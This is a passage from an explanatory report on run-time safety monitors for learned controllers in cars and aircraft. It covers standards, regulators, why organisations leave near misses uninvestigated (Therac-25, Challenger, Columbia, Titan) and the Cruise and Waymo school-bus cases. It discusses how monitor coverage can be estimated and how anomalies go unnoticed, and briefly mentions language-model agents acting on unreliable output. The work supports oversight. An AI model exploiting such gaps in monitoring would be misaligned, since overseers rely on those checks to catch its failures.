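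#### Why crash rates do not settle it

No outside party appears to have published a measurement of what any of these checks contributes. Waymo's overall record is good, but the crash rate is the product of two unknown quantities:

crash rate = hazard rate × (1 − coverage).

Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, but that rate alone doesn't show how many crashes the checks prevent. It could come from a controller that would cause 6.7 injury crashes per million miles and checks that avert 90% of them, or from a controller that would cause only 0.70 and checks that avert 4%. Losing the checks would make the cars ten times as dangerous in the first case, but would raise the crash rate by only about 4% in the second.

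A company could use its own logs to estimate how many crashes a check has prevented. It would replay each intervention in simulation with the check disabled and record whether the car crashed. It would also have to count the stops that prevented nothing. Outside researchers could repeat the analysis on a random sample, but they would need access to the logs and the software.

### What standards and regulators require

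None of the main standards and regulations demands a simple, non-learned channel for every machine with a learned controller. Several demand independence from a developer who wants credit for having two channels. This was the position in October 2026:

| Document | Status | Simple non-learned channel |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, industrial control systems | 2010 edition, under revision | Not demanded, but a separate protection system is one way to comply |
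| ISO 26262, road vehicles | 2018 edition, under revision | Not demanded |
| ASTM F3269, aircraft | Voluntary practice, 2021 edition | In effect demanded of those who use the practice |
| UL 4600, autonomous products | Voluntary standard, 2023 edition | Not demanded |
| European aviation rules on machine learning | Proposal published in November 2025 | Recommended where other evidence is insufficient |
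| UN regulation on automated driving | Not yet in force | Not demanded |

#### Independence between channels

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems. Clause 7.5 of Part 1 covers control systems that were not built to the standard, which would include most learned controllers. The developer may not claim that such a system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, however good its record, and must keep it separate from the safety system. If the target is one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, the safety system therefore has to reduce the risk a hundredfold. Clause 7.6 requires developers who treat protective systems as independent to consider common-cause failures, including those from shared parts and maintenance procedures.

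ISO 26262 adapts this approach to cars. It grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. Clause 5 of Part 9 lets a developer divide a grade D requirement between two channels, for example by developing a monitor to grade D and the main controller only to ordinary quality standards. This division seems well suited to a learned controller, but it has two conditions. The channels must be sufficiently independent, which the developer shows with the analysis of dependent failures in clause 7. Each channel must also satisfy the original safety requirement by itself, so an emergency brake that prevents half of all rear-end crashes would not qualify.

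The standard predates the wide use of learned controllers in cars. A later document, ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, gives guidance on machine learning in road vehicles. It treats monitors and redundancy as possible safety measures and leaves the choice to the developer.

#### Run-time assurance and safety cases

ASTM F3269 is the document closest to the Simplex architecture. It describes how a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions can limit the behaviour of a complex aircraft function, which can be a neural network. The protective parts need assurance that matches the severity of the hazard. In practice this favours conventional software, because established aviation methods for verifying code do not work on trained networks. Use of the document is voluntary, and an applicant still has to persuade the aviation authority to accept it.

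The UL 4600 standard requires the developer of an autonomous product to produce a safety case, and it lists topics that the case must address. Clause 8 covers the autonomous functions, including machine learning, clause 10 covers dependability and redundancy, and clause 17 requires an independent assessment. A developer can argue for safety with or without a simple monitor, as long as the argument and evidence are sound.

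#### Regulators

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules on trustworthy machine learning in November 2025, and consultation ran into 2026. The technical basis is a concept paper from March 2024. Under its objective SRM-01, applicants should add a layer of protection if their evidence about the training process and the model's explainability is insufficient. The agency's example is to monitor the model's output in operation and switch to a traditional backup system when necessary. This is the clearest official recommendation of a non-learned fallback among these documents.

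For cars, a United Nations working party endorsed a draft regulation on automated driving in January 2026. Its parent body scheduled the adoption vote for June. New UN regulations normally take at least six months after adoption to enter into force, so no car could hold an approval under this one in October 2026. The draft requires an audited safety management system, a safety case, tests on tracks and roads, and monitoring after sale. It also requires safety comparable to that of a competent and careful human driver. It does not prescribe an architecture, so an approval authority would have to judge from the safety case whether an end-to-end controller without a separate check is safe enough.

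Until then, countries that apply UN rules approve vehicles under narrower regulations, such as No. 157, which has covered automated lane keeping since 2021. The United States has no equivalent approval before sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, none of which requires an independent channel alongside a learned driving system.

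## Why do organisations leave anomalies uninvestigated?

When a monitor stops a car in time, it also records what the learned controller was about to do, but the record makes other cars safer only if somebody finds out what went wrong. Engineers call an unexpected result, such as an unexplained intervention or a dent in a heat shield, an anomaly. A near miss is an event that could have ended in an accident but did not, partly by chance. After many accidents, investigators have found that people had known of similar anomalies for months or years.

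### Judging a decision by its result

A near miss may go uninvestigated because it looks like a success. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested this by asking students and NASA employees and contractors to read about a project manager and rate him. In the story, which Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen retold in the Harvard Business Review in 2011, the manager was short of time, so he skipped a peer review and launched an unmanned spacecraft without investigating a possible design flaw. In one version, the mission succeeded. In another, the flaw caused a problem and the craft was lost. In the third, the same problem occurred, but the craft could keep sending data because the sun happened to be in the right position.

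Participants rated a manager who avoided losing the craft only by luck about as highly as the successful manager. They rated both higher than the manager who lost the craft, even though the lucky and unlucky managers had made the same decisions about the same flaw.

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. Baron and Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 in an experiment with 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment with 692 people recruited online in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023). Each participant read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition who could have a bypass operation. The operation would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. If survivors live to 70 on average, the operation gives him 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 expected years instead of 10, so choosing it was reasonable whatever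 happened next.

Some participants learned that the operation had succeeded and others that it had failed. Those who read about a success rated the decision 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher, depending on whether the patient or his physician had made it. If we pick one person from each group at random, the one who read about the success will give the higher rating roughly 70 to 80% of the time. Among people who said outcomes should not count, the difference was still 0.64 standard deviations, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 0.21 to 1.08.

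Judging a manager by results can be sensible when an outsider cannot see what the manager knew, because a failure is then some evidence that the manager overlooked something. But that does not explain the bypass experiment, in which everyone read the same odds.

### What a lucky escape should teach

Dillon and Tinsley also tested whether near misses change later decisions. Students planned the daily operations of a simulated Mars rover and could look up estimates of wheel damage. Everyone received the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often.

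Some relaxation after a lucky escape is justified. Suppose a car sometimes brakes late, and an engineer thinks it equally likely that such an event leads to a crash one time in 10 or one time in 1,000. Her average estimate is about 5.1%. If three late stops then pass without a crash, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of the worse case from 50% to

0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.999³) ≈ 42%,

and her average estimate falls to 4.3%.

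But the three events also show that late braking happens. If she had assumed one late stop in 100,000 trips and now finds three in 1,000, her estimate of the crash rate should rise by a factor of about 250, from 0.5 to 130 per million trips. A near miss is therefore mild evidence that a hazard is less harmful than assumed, but it can also be strong evidence that the hazard is more common, which people overlook when they record the near miss as a success.

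Dillon and Tinsley concluded that people felt safer after near misses without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. If so, showing managers the correct probability may not make them more cautious.

### Disasters avoided and disasters that almost happened

A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) reports that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate later danger and take fewer precautions, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened take more precautions. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating a house before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, and among people with different levels of real expertise.

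AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses* uses researchers' terms, calling a near miss "resilient" if good work seems to have prevented the accident and "vulnerable" if luck seems to have done so. The same intervention by a car's monitor can support both readings. One engineer may conclude that the safety system works, and another that the controller would have hit a lorry.

People also differ in how they interpret a near miss. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-question scale, developed with 298 respondents, that predicts how someone will respond to a near-miss scenario. *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events* reports that people prompted to think in concrete detail rated the near-miss manager higher than people prompted to think abstractly did.

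These experiments isolate one cause, which an accident investigation cannot do, but their conditions are very different from those of an engineer's work. Participants read a short description, make a decision and bear few consequences. They cannot ask a colleague, inspect a damaged part or return to the question later. Rating a manager is also different from deciding whether to open an investigation. Much of the work comes from one small group of researchers, and a large share of published findings in the social sciences do not hold up when other teams repeat the studies.

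Professional experience does not seem to remove the effect. Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* covers a 2011 study by the same group, in which both risk professionals and the public took fewer precautions after near misses with floods and hurricanes. Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. The studies of farmers reviewed in *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?* differ on whether a near miss makes people more or less careful, and any gain in caution may fade with time.

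The best field evidence comes from Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), who compared the records of American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after accidents and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after incidents that gave no clear warning of serious danger. This result agrees with the experiments and does not depend on invented scenarios, though it cannot show what anyone at the airlines was thinking.

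### The overdoses that could not be reproduced

Some organisations investigate an anomaly but stop when they cannot find a cause. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. At least three died of their injuries. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed what the company and the hospitals knew at each point.

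The machine could treat patients with a weak electron beam, or with X-rays produced by firing a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target. The strong beam was dangerous if the target was not in place. Earlier models had hardware interlocks, separate circuits that stopped the strong beam from firing without the target. AECL replaced these with software, some of it reused from the older machines.

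After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault. They suspected a small switch that reported the position of the turntable carrying the target, and they changed that part of the design, but the overdoses continued. The company had claimed that the change made the machine at least 100,000 times safer, while acknowledging that it was not certain of the cause.

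In March 1986, a patient in Tyler, Texas, received a dose that simulations later put at 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180. AECL's engineers tested the machine, could not reproduce the error and told the hospital that an overdose was impossible. They suggested that the patient had received an electric shock instead. The hospital found no electrical fault and put the machine back into service, and a second patient received a fatal overdose four days later.

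The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could produce the fault at will. The fault depended on typing speed. If an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within about eight seconds, while the machine was setting its magnets, one part of the software missed the correction. Engineers who typed slowly and carefully never saw the error.

Failing to reproduce a rare fault in tests is weak evidence that the fault does not exist. If the conditions occur in one treatment in 1,000, an engineer who runs 100 tests has a 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90% chance of finding nothing. Another error in the same software, which caused the last overdose, shows how narrow the conditions can be. A counter that could hold 256 values returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the software skipped a safety check when the counter was zero. The overdose could happen only if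 the operator pressed a button at exactly that moment.

AECL's confidence in the software made the failed tests look more convincing than they were. Its 1983 safety analysis had assumed that the program contained no design errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion. The older Therac-20 had the same typing fault, but it seemed to support this confidence because its interlocks blocked the beam and the only sign of trouble was a blown fuse. For years, nobody asked why fuses blew about three times a week at a teaching centre in Chicago whenever new students started using the machine.

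Leveson and Turner object to explaining the accidents by these coding errors alone. They argue that AECL wrongly treated each overdose as the product of a single fault that it could find and fix, when the machine had no independent protection against the next one. The patients' burns were evidence in their own right, and an organisation can accept that an event happened while admitting that it does not know why. This holds even on a reading more sympathetic to the engineers, who had reason to suspect the switch and no way of knowing that typing speed mattered.

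### Damage that became acceptable

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had known since the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, that the gas could erode the rings. They had analysed the damage, run tests and concluded that a ring would still seal with more erosion than they had seen.

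In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how NASA came to accept anomalies as normal, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. Engineers find an anomaly that the design does not allow, study it, and find a reason to consider the risk acceptable. When the next flight returns safely with similar damage, they treat that damage as within experience and become willing to accept slightly more. On Vaughan's account, managers largely followed NASA's procedures, which let them approve each small step without comparing it with the original design.

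Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission into the Challenger accident, criticised NASA's reasoning about erosion of the booster O-rings. The erosion had reached a third of the depth at which a ring was expected to fail, and NASA officials had described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman pointed out that the design allowed no erosion at all. If a beam in a bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack.

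#### Columbia

Seventeen years later, on 1 February 2003, Columbia disintegrated as it returned to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and punched a hole in the left wing. Engineers Ireland recounts that the shuttle's heat protection was designed on the assumption that no debris would hit it. Inspections after flights found that debris had hit and damaged it, but as shuttles kept returning safely, NASA came to treat the strikes as a maintenance matter rather than a threat to the flight.

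The shuttle's record of surviving foam loss was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board knew of six earlier flights that had lost foam from the same part of the tank as Columbia did on its last flight. All six shuttles returned. By the formula for records with no failures, six safe returns rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk of losing the shuttle above 1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 39% per event. The true risk may have been far lower, but six flights were too few to show that.

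The board that investigated the Columbia accident described much the same process as Vaughan's theory. Its report is not fully independent support for the theory, because Vaughan worked with the board on the chapter that compares Columbia with Challenger. However, the sequence of decisions is well documented in both cases and does not depend on her interpretation.

Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents in complex systems, argued in 1999 that Vaughan's account wrongly put culture in the place of power, and that Challenger flew because managers overruled the engineers who objected. Vaughan's explanation fits the four years in which the engineers themselves accepted more and more O-ring erosion, while Perrow's is a better fit for the evening before the launch.

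#### Who has to prove what

On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against launching. The forecast was near freezing, and the coldest earlier launch had been at 53 °F (12 °C). NASA's managers challenged the recommendation over the telephone. Thiokol's managers then conferred without NASA, set aside their engineers' objections and approved the launch. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe, but this time they had to show that it was not.

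Reversing the burden of proof can change a decision even when nobody's estimate of the risk changes, and it matters more when there is less data. Suppose the evidence suggests a 20% chance that the seal will fail. A manager who requires proof of safety cancels the launch because a 20% chance of disaster is far too high, while one who requires proof of danger approves it because the engineers cannot show that failure is likely.

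After engineers saw film of foam striking the space shuttle Columbia, they asked for pictures of its wing in orbit. Managers turned the requests down because nobody had established a need for the pictures, though the engineers needed them to show that there was one. The engineers had to rely on a computer model calibrated with pieces of debris hundreds of times smaller than the foam, and its result was too uncertain to persuade anyone.

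### Recordings from a damaged hull

The Titan submersible had sensors to monitor for the kind of hull failure that destroyed it. OceanGate, an American company, used Titan to take passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 metres down. The hull was carbon fibre, which can fail suddenly when its layers separate, so OceanGate fitted acoustic sensors to detect cracking and strain gauges to measure deformation. The hull imploded on 18 June 2023, during Titan's 88th dive, and killed all five people aboard.

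There was a warning eleven months before Titan imploded. Fox News' *US Coast Guard releases underwater video footage of Titan submersible wreckage* quotes the NTSB's finding that one or more delaminations, separations between the layers, probably formed after Titan surfaced from dive 80. Ladkin's *NTSB Report on the Titan Loss* (2025) describes very loud noises at the time. OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush, attributed the noise to the hull shifting in its frame. The damage grew over later dives, and the hull suffered further damage of unknown origin after dive 82. Titan made seven dives with a damaged hull, according to Popular Science's *OceanGate’s ‘Titan’ went on 7 dives with a damaged hull before implosion*.

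A simple comparison of strain readings between dives could have revealed the change in Titan's hull. An undamaged hull should show about the same strain at a given depth on every dive, so an engineer can subtract one dive's readings from the next dive's. At a public hearing in 2024, NTSB engineer Don Kramer showed that Titan's strain readings had shifted after dive 80. NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) lists OceanGate's flawed analysis of the strain and acoustic data among the safety issues. The company did not realise that the hull was damaged and that it had to take the vessel out of service immediately.

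According to the Coast Guard's report, as summarised by The Jerusalem Post, OceanGate never aborted a dive because of a monitoring alert. The company then stored Titan outdoors through a Canadian winter, which exposed the hull to damaging temperature changes, and did no preventive maintenance before the fatal mission.

Shuttle managers recognised damage and accepted it, but OceanGate does not seem to have recognised the damage to Titan. It had an innocent explanation for the noise, and its method of analysis could not have shown that explanation to be wrong. Having a monitor may have made matters worse, because without sensors the company would have had no data to support its belief that the hull was sound, although nobody can say whether it would then have stopped diving.

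David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, also warned the company about the monitor itself. He objected in 2018 that acoustic sensors might detect a failure only milliseconds before an implosion, and OceanGate fired him. In run-time assurance terms, his concern was that the hull might already have left its recoverable states by the time the alarm sounded. The sensors gave more notice than he feared, with a warning on dive 80, eight dives before the implosion.

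### Deadlines

Investigating an anomaly takes time that schedules usually don't allow for. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* quotes the Columbia accident board's finding that NASA's goals of cost, schedule and safety conflicted, and that "Safety lost out." NASA's managers were working towards a deadline of 19 February 2004 for a major part of the International Space Station. After a foam strike damaged one of the boosters in October 2002, they let the next two shuttles, the second of which was Columbia, fly before the investigation was due.

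Budgets have a similar effect over longer periods. NASA (2013) attributes the flawed mirror of the Hubble Space Telescope partly to cuts in testing to save money. In the 1990s the agency tried to build spacecraft faster and more cheaply, but moved back towards conservative management after losing two Mars missions in 1999.

It is harder to show that a deadline caused any particular decision. Challenger's launch had already been postponed several times that month, so managers were willing to delay it for reasons they accepted. Vaughan argues that pressure acted mostly indirectly, by making continued flight the default, so that a halt needed justification. Perrow describes managers as acting more deliberately. The telephone conference fits both accounts, because a manager who sincerely believed the seals were safe would have asked the engineers for the same proof as one who mainly wanted to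 launch. It would be easier to separate the effects of deadlines and beliefs in an experiment than from the historical record, but the near-miss experiments did not vary time pressure.

### Warnings that did not reach the right people

An anomaly can also look isolated because each person has seen only one. When the Tyler hospital asked AECL whether other Therac-25 machines had overdosed anyone, the company said it knew of no such cases, though it had already investigated the overdose in Hamilton. A month earlier, it had given a hospital in Yakima, Washington, the same answer about a patient with unexplained burns. Each hospital had to interpret its own accidents, though all six accidents at the four hospitals would have been hard to dismiss if seen together.

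The senior NASA officials who gave final approval for Challenger's launch did not know that Thiokol's engineers had argued against it. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy. Each level of an organisation passes a shorter summary to the next, so a doubt that takes an hour to explain is eventually left out, even if nobody tries to hide it.

The loss of Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 is a clear example of an anomaly left uninvestigated. One team's software reported the effect of small thruster firings in pound-force seconds, while the navigation software expected newton-seconds, so every value was wrong by a factor of 4.45. Navigators noticed months before arrival that the figures didn't fit. They discussed the discrepancy in e-mails but did not enter it in the project's formal anomaly system, so nobody had the duty to resolve it, and the spacecraft came too close to Mars.

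Poor communication is easy to find after an accident, because investigators can read every message and see who did not receive it. They rarely check how often similar warnings failed to reach the right people and no accident followed. Better communication alone would not have saved the Titan submersible, since the chief executive was aboard on many dives and knew about the bang.

### Were the warnings clear at the time?

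A general objection to learning from accident reports is that people who know how a story ended find the ending more predictable than they would have beforehand. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975 with accounts of little-known historical events. Readers who knew the outcome rated it as more probable than readers who did not, even when asked to answer as if they had not known it.

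Engineers leave anomalies uninvestigated because there are so many warnings. When Columbia was lost, the shuttle had 4,222 components whose failure could destroy it, and NASA had waived its own requirements for 3,233 of them. An investigator who knows that foam caused the accident can search the files for earlier warnings about foam, but a manager in January 2003 had thousands of warnings to consider, most of which never led to an accident.

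Lists of ignored near misses compiled by looking back from failures can't show whether near misses predict accidents. Engineers Ireland reports that Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen found several near misses before every failure they examined. Successful projects may have had just as many, so testing the link would require comparing the two groups.

Complaints about unintended acceleration rose from under 10% of all complaints about the Toyota Camry in 2000 to almost 50% in 2009, and Toyota had introduced a new acceleration system in 2001. The three researchers treat each complaint as a near miss that the company could have investigated. In 2011, however, American regulators reported that a ten-month study with NASA had found no electronic fault that could explain the dangerous cases. They identified two mechanical causes, which were sticking pedals and floor mats that trapped the pedal. The rise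 deserved an investigation, but publicity also produces complaints, and the rise did not point to the cause that many people assumed.

The Challenger data illustrate both sides. Before the accident, 23 flights had returned boosters that engineers could inspect, and seven showed heat damage to the O-rings in the joints. All four of the coldest launches were among those seven. If temperature made no difference, the chance of this would be

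C(7,4) / C(23,4) = 35 / 8,855,

or about 1 in 250. The engineers did not make this comparison on the night before the launch, because their charts left out the flights without damage. On the other hand, we choose to compare the coldest flights because we know what happened on a cold morning. An analyst in 1985 could have divided the flights by humidity, wind, supplier or date, and with 20 such attempts, a pattern with a chance of 1 in 250 would appear about 8% of the time.

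The warning was strong even after this correction, and other evidence does not depend on hindsight. Boisjoly wrote in July 1985 that a seal failure could cost the crew their lives. Columbia's engineers asked for pictures of the shuttle while it was still in orbit. Lochridge objected to Titan's monitoring five years before the implosion. They identified the right hazard from the information available at the time, although we hear less about worried engineers who turned out to be wrong.

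Engineers Ireland suggests comparing what happened with what the design required. The shuttle's specification allowed no debris strikes, so anybody could recognise a strike as a departure from it without knowing the outcome. This answers the objection that nobody could have seen the anomaly. It only partly helps in deciding which anomaly to investigate first, because an organisation with 3,233 waivers has many recorded departures from its requirements.

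### Controllers whose decisions cannot be traced

The lack of a known cause is likely to be the most serious of these obstacles for learned controllers. Once Hager could reproduce the Therac-25's fault, programmers could find the lines of code responsible, but an end-to-end network has no such lines. Gao and colleagues make this connection with a hypothetical robot that fails to secure a cup. Engineers can replay the event and retrain the network until it succeeds, but this resembles AECL's redesign of the switch, because retraining may remove this one failure without showing what caused it.

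People may also accept repeated anomalies more readily in a learned system, because they expect it to make occasional errors. The first eroded ring is a deviation if the specification forbids all erosion, but one missed lorry is acceptable if the only requirement is 99.99% accuracy on a test set. In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's term to companies that let language models act on output they know to be unreliable. He argues that these companies mistake the absence of a successful attack for evidence of security. His examples come from software agents rather than cars or aircraft, and he did not measure how often this happens.

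Nobody appears to have tested directly whether engineers investigate fewer anomalies when they cannot trace the controller's decisions. Researchers could adapt Dillon and Tinsley's method by giving two groups of engineers the same near misses, providing only one group with readable intermediate results, and counting how many events each group chose to investigate.

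## What makes an alarm lead to an investigation?

Each correct intervention by a monitor is a recorded near miss by the learned controller. Engineers can study these records to look for the causes and to estimate how many similar hazards the monitor has missed.

### Estimating the missed hazards

Let c be the monitor's coverage and H the number of hazards that the controller causes over some period. The monitor averts N = cH of them, so the number it misses is

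H − N = N(1 − c)/c.

With 90% coverage, 18 correct interventions imply an average of 20 hazards, two of which the monitor missed. If hazards arise independently, there is about a 14% chance that the monitor missed none, so a month with 18 interventions and no crash is weak evidence that it catches everything. The estimate of missed hazards also depends heavily on coverage, rising to 4.5 if coverage is 80% and falling to about one if it is 95%. Coverage can change when engineers retrain the controller, so they need a figure for the current version.

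N must exclude false alarms. If a fleet logs 60 interventions and replays in simulation show that 18 of them prevented a crash, N is 18. Using all 60 would give an estimate of 6.7 missed hazards, more than three times too high.

The formula does not cover hazards that the monitor was not built to detect, and these never appear in its log, however often they occur. A company can learn of them only from another check or from people outside the car.

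### What a record must contain

To reconstruct an intervention, engineers need at least five things:

- **Inputs:** the sensor data from before the intervention, with exact times. The Therac-25's typing fault appeared only if the operator corrected an entry within about eight seconds.
- **Software version:** the exact weights and code, because a later version may behave differently on the same data.
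- **Proposed action:** what the controller wanted to do. The monitor replaced this command, so the car's movements do not reveal it.
- **The monitor's reason:** for example, a measured distance of 22 metres when the threshold was 23.8.
- **Outcome:** what happened next, and what anyone did about it.

American regulators asked for much the same in an investigation of Waymo. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required the software version for each incident and video from at least 30 seconds before a possible violation until 30 seconds after it. NHTSA also asked how Waymo had learned of each incident and whether the company had taken any cars off the road. Waymo had to show the car's planned path next to the paths it had predicted for other road users, and add further views of its perception and planning if those paths did not explain the car's behaviour. An end-to-end controller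 might have no predicted paths to show.

The log should also include a sample of uneventful drives for comparison, which the engineers' charts lacked before the Challenger launch.

### What helps people recognise a near miss

A complete log helps only if someone treats its entries as warnings. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied 64 American airlines and found that they failed to learn from near misses that looked harmless, among which the researchers counted nuisance warnings and false alarms. However, airlines cannot investigate everything. According to Madsen, quoted in Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016), crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of commercial flights.

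Experiments have shown that people tend to see near misses as successes. *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events*, by Dillon, Tinsley, Madsen and Rogers, examines whether a climate for safety can counteract this. The team also used NASA's database of in-flight anomalies. BYU News reported in 2014 that NASA recognised more anomalies as near misses when its leaders emphasised safety and when the project was more significant.

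This association may have other explanations. Leaders tend to talk about safety after an accident, when engineers are already more alert, and an important project may have more staff to examine its data. Even after a near miss is recognised, somebody still has to find the cause and correct it.

Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers (2014), in *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects*, consider messages from the organisation as a remedy. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, where Rogers worked, introduced "Pause and Learn" sessions, in which project teams stop after a milestone to discuss what happened. Nobody appears to have measured whether projects with these sessions have fewer failures. Nobody appears to have measured the effect of the airline researchers' advice either, which is to collect more kinds of near miss and look for the root causes of deviations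 that people have come to accept as normal.

#### Reporting without punishment

People may also recognise a near miss and keep quiet about it. In 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain ridge, killing all 92 people aboard. Weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach procedure and narrowly escaped, but United had warned only its own pilots. The United States started the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to address this problem.

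Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers send their reports to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator does not normally penalise an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports does not measure how common a problem is.

In 2001 Denmark made reporting mandatory for air traffic controllers but guaranteed them confidentiality and freedom from punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to Peter Nørbjerg of Naviair, the Danish air traffic company. The increase is strong evidence that fear of punishment had suppressed reports, but it does not show that accidents became rarer.

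A learned controller's log records errors automatically, so the record doesn't depend on an operator who might hide a mistake to protect their career. The company that owns the log may still have reasons to keep it private.

### What American companies must report

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in effect since 16 June 2025, gives companies five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or send someone to hospital, and requires monthly reports of others. The amendment kept the order's basic structure but eased some of its duties (Sidley, *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*). One change exempts some crashes that cause less than $1,000 of damage (Automotive Service Association, *Federal government announces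 less stringent rules for autonomous vehicles*, 2025).

In a 2026 notice about the order, NHTSA confirmed that the duties apply specifically to these crashes. A company therefore doesn't have to report that a monitor stopped a car just in time to avoid a crash, or that a car drove past a school bus without hitting anyone.

#### The Cruise crash

Even a mandatory crash report can leave out the most important fact. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but ran her over before stopping. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

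The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. Cruise's staff did not mention it at those meetings. They were relying on a video to show it, but a poor internet connection interfered with the playback. Quinn Emanuel blamed bad judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that Cruise had intended to deceive them. Cruise's written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

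California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned of the dragging from another agency, obtained the full video and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business. The car had recorded the event and staff had recognised its importance within hours, so better logging or near-miss training would not have helped.

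### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights flash and its stop arm, a sign on the side of the bus, is extended. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, close to children getting off. Michigan Public (2025) reports that WXIA-TV, a local station, broadcast a video that month.

NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October, and its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) gives "Media Reports" as the reason. The agency had only this one report, but it judged that similar earlier incidents were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

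#### What Waymo found

Waymo had begun to notice the problem itself. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the first known event was also on 22 September, and the company identified it through field monitoring. A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then continued before the stop arm had retracted. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and found a cause.

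Waymo's cars are designed not to obstruct priority vehicles, which include buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car correctly waiting for a school bus was obstructing it, and the car moved off. The rule about priority vehicles was older than the release and had not caused this dangerous behaviour until the prediction software changed. Testing either part alone can miss this kind of interaction.

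On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to release a correction without waiting for the next scheduled update. All affected cars had it by 17 November, 56 days after the first known event. On 2 December, the company decided to recall 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to the fault.

#### What the bus cameras found

The school district in Austin, Texas, had an independent check. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district had installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026), software picks out possible violations from the footage, the camera company's staff review them, and the school police decide whether to send the vehicle's owner a citation.

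By 20 November, the district had recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars since August. Five had occurred after 5 November, when Waymo reported that its updates were in place, though some of those cars may not yet have had the new software. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., but Waymo refused. On 24 November, an NHTSA official asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating at those times, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

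In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test with two of its cars. The cameras recorded further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, bringing the total to 24.

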